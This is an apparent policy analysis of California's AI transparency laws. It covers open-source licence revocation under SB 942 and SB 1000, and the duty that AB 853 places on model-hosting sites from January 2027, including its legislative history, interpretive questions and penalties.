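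The point about irrevocable licences was sound. Apache 2.0, a widely used open-source licence, grants copyright permission irrevocably, so a developer that had released a model under it could not have obeyed an order to withdraw that permission. SB 942 had contained a revocation duty from the start, so the problem existed before June, but SB 1000 was about to extend the duty to small open projects. The argument that the duty was unnecessary was weaker, because it holds for someone who offers an altered model to the public but not for a firm that runs one privately and publishes the unmarked pictures.

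The coalition proposed following the EU's code of practice on AI transparency instead. According to GitHub, open-source developers do enough under the code if they notify downstream users of best practices in their documentation. The EU can more easily rely on such notices because whoever builds an app from downloaded weights must mark its output. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig explain that the EU rules apply to complete systems such as apps, including open-source ones, but not to bare models.

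California does not make this distinction clearly. The Act defines a GenAI system as any AI that can generate synthetic content, and its definition of a hosting platform refers to the "model weights" of such a system. Copying the EU's approach to licensees would have solved the revocation problem but would not have settled whether someone who publishes only weights must mark the model's output.

Bradley Kühn replied on 3 July for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports free and open-source software. In *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, Kühn (2026) called the objection moot because no generative AI system in wide public use was close to being open source. He noted that GitHub had not named any model that the law would obstruct.

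This describes ChatGPT and GitHub's own Copilot well, since both run on company servers, but not downloadable image models. Black Forest Labs released one such model, FLUX.1 schnell, under Apache 2.0 and another, FLUX.1 dev, under a non-commercial licence. The Apache permission is irrevocable whether or not the training data are public, so it would not help Kühn's case to argue that weights without their training data are not truly open source. SB 1000 also removed the user threshold, so wide use no longer matters.

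Kühn was more careful about the licences themselves. He pointed out that permissive licences such as MIT let redistributors add their own terms, so a company could release a model under MIT with an extra condition that satisfied California. This would work for new releases but could not change the terms of copies people already had. The extra condition would also remove the certainty the coalition wanted to protect.

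His other example was the GPL, a licence that requires modified versions to stay under the same terms. It ends automatically when someone breaks those terms, and Kühn argued that the June draft's word "terminate" matched this exactly. But removing an AI label does not in itself break the GPL. For that case, he relied on a clause that requires anyone who cannot satisfy both the licence and another legal obligation to stop distributing the software. This avoids a contradiction between the GPL and the Act, but only by stopping distribution of the model.

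WITNESS (2026), a civil society organisation that helps people record and preserve audiovisual evidence, found Kühn's analysis persuasive. In a letter to Becker on 17 August, it asked the legislature to keep the termination rule. It wrote that a provider's own compliance protects nobody once a licensee has changed the system to drop its disclosures, and that termination is then "the only tool available". This argument overlooked the direct duty on a licensee who offers the altered system to the public. It was much more accurate for private use, where the Act places no marking duty on the user.

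WITNESS also pointed out that Content Credentials are tied to the exact bytes of a file, so even a harmless crop breaks the link. It had found such breaks to be among the most common ways provenance data disappears. It proposed that an AI system that crops or converts a marked picture should create a new record pointing back to the original. The legislature did not add this requirement, and the final text does not otherwise solve the problem.

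Four days after that letter, the Assembly made termination optional, which met the coalition's main objection. A maker with an irrevocable licence can now send a notice and leave the permission in place. State law then requires the licensee to comply or stop, whatever the open-source licence allows. CalMatters lists none of the coalition's four members among the organisations that took a position on the bill, and GitHub's post still describes the June draft. The coalition did not get everything it asked for, since a maker who knows of a violation must still act within 72 hours and may have to report the licensee. A paragraph in the model's documentation would probably be enough for the first notice, which is due when the maker grants the licence.

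## What must sites that host downloadable models do from January 2027?

From 1 January 2027, anyone who runs a website or app that lets Californians download generative models may not knowingly offer one that does not place the hidden marks the Act requires. The duty applies to sites of any size. The Act does not specify how much a host must find out about the models on its site.

### The text of the duty

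AB 853 added this duty as section 22757.3.2 of the Business and Professions Code. Under the California Legislature's final text, a host "shall not knowingly make available a GenAI system" that does not embed the disclosures section 22757.3 requires of providers.

A hosting platform is any website or app from which Californians can download a GenAI system's "source code or model weights". Free downloads count, and there is no minimum number of users, whereas the rules for large online platforms start at two million users a month. The Build, a blog for software engineers, reads the definition as covering Hugging Face and GitHub, as well as a single project's release page or a university's mirror site. A site that only lets people use a model through a web page is not a host, although the company behind it may be a covered provider.

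The drafting is careless. The definition lacks the word "of" before "a generative artificial intelligence system", and the phrase "by a resident of the state" could refer to the person who made the system. An earlier draft covered websites that made a system available "for use by a resident of the state", so the phrase almost certainly describes the person who downloads it. The duty also refers to a "GenAI system hosting platform", but the defined term is "GenAI hosting platform". A court would probably treat the two terms as the same.

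The final text of SB 1000 on CalMatters leaves the definition and section 22757.3.2 unchanged. But it rewrites section 22757.3, so the models that hosts offer must now meet the revised marking rules, including the one on altered content.

The duty has no exception for older models, so a host that still offers a 2023 model on 1 January 2027 has to comply for that model too. By contrast, AB 853's duty for camera makers covers only devices first produced in 2028 or later.

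### How the clause entered AB 853

Wicks introduced AB 853 in February 2025 as a placeholder and turned it into a bill about cameras and platforms in March. It had no hosting clause in April, when the Assembly's privacy and judiciary committees approved it 11–1 and 9–0. The digest of each version in CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025) shows that the clause first appeared on 23 May, when the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the bill with amendments. The full Assembly passed the bill 58–2 ten days later, so neither of the committees responsible for the policy had examined the clause.

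The Senate Judiciary Committee's July analysis described the hosting clause in one paragraph without assessing it. The analysis did consider whether camera makers could comply, and Wicks agreed to give them two more years. The Senate Appropriations Committee listed the hosting clause first in its August summary, so senators had at least some notice of it.

Amendments on 5 September then narrowed the clause. The table compares the versions that the Office of Senate Floor Analyses described before and after that date.

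| | Before 5 September 2025 | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Who is a host | A website that makes a system available for use | A website or app that offers source code or weights for download |
| Knowledge | No requirement | The host must act "knowingly" |
| Marks the system must place | Those in section 22757.3, if permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove | Those in section 22757.3 |
| Tools made mainly to remove marks | Banned | No rule |
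| Start | No separate date | 1 January 2027 |

The most important concession was adding the word "knowingly". Shortening the description of the marks mattered less, because section 22757.3 has its own durability requirement.

The Senate passed the bill 30–6 on 11 September, and the Assembly accepted the Senate's changes 60–4 the next day, according to LegiScan. The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), which members had for the Assembly vote, summarised the platform and camera duties but left out the hosting clause. It mentioned hosts only in a passage quoted from the bill's opponents.

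### Did anyone object to the hosting clause?

CITED, the bill's sponsor, argued that people can no longer reliably tell AI content from human work. It wanted the bill to help them both when a device records something and when a platform distributes it. Consumer Reports made much the same argument, and neither organisation defended the hosting clause in its published statement. The other registered supporters were Tech Oversight California, TechEquity Action, Transparency Coalition.ai and Truepic.

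The Office of Senate Floor Analyses listed five opponents of the bill in September: TechNet, CCIA, the Consumer Technology Association, the Recording Industry Association of America and California Civil Liberties Advocacy. The Consumer Technology Association complained that the bill would "legislate before the tools for compliance are widely available". It had published its own provenance standard, but argued that companies need time to adopt any standard. In April, before the bill had a hosting clause, TechNet and CCIA had objected only to the camera and platform duties.

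The two associations eventually mentioned hosts. In a floor alert sent with its coalition partners, TechNet (2025) called the duties on large platforms and hosts "overly broad" and unclear, and complained that the bill did not settle who would be liable when someone modified content downstream. TechNet presented the hosting duty as a product of the 5 September amendments, but the clause had been in the bill since May and those amendments had weakened it. Its liability complaint also addressed edited content rather than edited models, which are the harder problem for a host.

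No model-hosting site was among the registered opponents. GitHub and Hugging Face joined the coalition against licence termination in 2026, but GitHub's post about the coalition's letter does not mention the hosting duty, which will apply to both companies. WITNESS also overlooked the duty that August, when it wrote that AB 853's protections would reach only large platforms that knowingly remove provenance data. From January 2027, someone who finds a model with its marking removed can report it to the site that offers it, which would then struggle to deny knowing.

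### What removing the user threshold did

The marking duty in Section 22757.3 applies to covered providers. When AB 853 passed, that meant makers of systems with more than a million monthly users, so the hosting clause arguably applied only to their models. The Build estimated that the threshold limited the Act to perhaps a dozen companies.

SB 1000 brought smaller makers under the Act by removing the threshold, which also greatly expanded the hosts' duty before it took effect. A host may now have to consider every image, video and audio model on its site, from any maker in any country, including one person's modified version. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in June 2026 that the bill would extend the Act to all GenAI systems, but its analysis did not discuss hosts.

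The clause could also be read to mean that the threshold never mattered to hosts. It refers to any "GenAI system", not only a covered provider's, so read literally it included hobbyists' models from the start. This reading is less convincing because it would have required a host to remove a small maker's model for lacking marks that the law did not require the maker to add.

The Act is also unclear about add-on files. Many people who adapt image models publish only a small file of extra weights, often called a LoRA, which changes the style of a base model but cannot produce a picture by itself. Such a file contains model weights but is probably not a GenAI system on its own.

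### What "knowingly" could require

The Act does not define "knowingly". On the narrowest interpretation, a host must know that a particular model places no marks, for example because it has received a user's complaint, read the model's documentation or tested the model. A broader interpretation would also cover a host that strongly suspects a problem and avoids checking. On the broadest, a general awareness that many models place no marks would be enough. Hosts almost certainly know this about image models, since Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig found no marks in the output of the five popular models they tried on Hugging Face's own pages.

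The narrowest interpretation fits the text best, because the clause refers to making available "a GenAI system", and a host has to know something about that system to offer it knowingly. But this interpretation gives hosts a reason to avoid testing, since a failed test would give them the knowledge that makes them liable. A prosecutor could also point out that SB 1000 expressly frees providers from monitoring their licensees but has no similar sentence for hosts.

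The Act also sets no deadline for a host to investigate a complaint or remove a model, although a provider has 72 hours to act against a licensee. A cautious host would probably hide the model first and investigate later, so models that comply could be hidden too.

The Build predicted in August that lawyers for hosting sites would recommend filters, geoblocking or a rule requiring uploaders to attest to compliance, rather than carefully assess each model. In its view, Becker intended none of these results. The post predates SB 1000's final amendments, but they did not change the hosting clause, so the forecast still applies.

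Of these responses, hosts seem most likely to choose attestation. It costs little, and a host that relied on an uploader's false statement could plausibly deny knowing the truth. The statement would protect the host much less if the upload visibly contained no marking software.

A filter is harder to build because the host would have to run each model and check its output for marks. The Act makes this somewhat easier, since providers must offer verification tools that other software can query. Geoblocking would stop most downloads from California and might take a site outside the definition, but it would cut off the many AI developers who work there.

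### Three cases

Suppose the hypothetical company Lantern Images uploads the weights of its image model to a hosting site together with a program that adds the required marks by default. The host can probably offer this package. The definition of a host, once its missing word is restored, refers to the source code or weights "of" a system, which suggests that a system can include more than its weights. This is less certain if the site lets people download the weights separately, because images made by running them with other software may lack the marks. Whether the host can offer the package also depends on whether the feasibility clause excuses marks that a user can switch off.

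Suppose a hobbyist in Fresno fine-tunes Lantern's model on photographs of old trains and uploads the new weights without the marking program. This version appears to add no disclosures to its output, unless Lantern had trained a watermark into the original weights and enough of it survived. Even that watermark would not carry every required item. The hobbyist has probably become a covered provider, and the host must not offer the model once the host knows the marks are missing. It is unclear whether the list of uploaded files is enough to give the host that knowledge. If Lantern discovered the change and told both the hobbyist and the host, there would be little doubt that the host knew.

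A text-only model counts as a GenAI system under the Act but places no disclosures. Read literally, the clause would therefore ban downloads of every open-weight language model in California. A court would almost certainly reject this result, because section 22757.3 does not require marks in text. However, many language models can write SVG, a text format that browsers display as a picture, and the Act does not specify whether SVG counts as image content.

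Until 2029, hosts can also offer systems without marks if those systems are designed primarily as assistive technology. They may find it hard to verify an uploader's claim that a system qualifies.

### How large are the penalties for hosts?

A host that breaks the hosting rule is a "violator" under the Act and owes $5,000 per violation. Each day counts as a separate violation for covered providers, large online platforms and capture device manufacturers, but hosts are not on that list. AB 853 added the platforms and manufacturers to the list and created the hosting duty in the same bill. SB 1000 amended the same section a year later without adding hosts, so the omission may be deliberate.

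It is therefore unclear how a court would count a host's violations. If it counted each model once, a site that knowingly offered 1,000 unmarked models would owe $5 million, at $5,000 per model, no matter how long they stayed online. A provider's penalty, by contrast, would grow every day. If the court counted each download, the host's total could be far higher.

The largest hosts may still face daily penalties. A public "file-sharing platform" with enough users counts as a large online platform, and the Act does not define file sharing. If GitHub or Hugging Face qualifies, a prosecutor could argue that daily penalties apply to every breach of the Act by the site, including of the hosting duty.

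Prosecutors have little financial reason to pursue a host over one model. The Senate's fiscal analysts estimated the staff cost of an eight-hour court day at about $10,500, more than twice the penalty for a single violation. The state's Department of Justice estimated that it would need about $1 million or less to enforce all of AB 853, including the cost of two deputy attorneys general. In April 2026, the Senate Appropriations Committee warned that SB 1000's wider definition of a covered provider could lead to more lawsuits.

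### Preparations and possible legal challenges

Neither GitHub nor Hugging Face appears to have announced how it will comply in January. The Build advised hosts to check before the end of the year whether they can tell which models produce standard-compliant provenance data. SB 1000 requires the Attorney General to set up a reporting channel, but only for providers to report licensees. Neither that bill nor AB 853 requires official guidance for hosts.

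Courts have blocked two other California laws from 2024, AB 2655 and AB 2839, on election deepfakes. A challenge to the hosting duty would raise different questions, because the duty restricts the distribution of software, while those laws regulate political content. A host might argue that publishing code and weights is protected speech, or that federal law shields it from liability for what its users upload. If a court struck down the hosting clause, AB 853's severability provision would keep the platform and camera duties in force.
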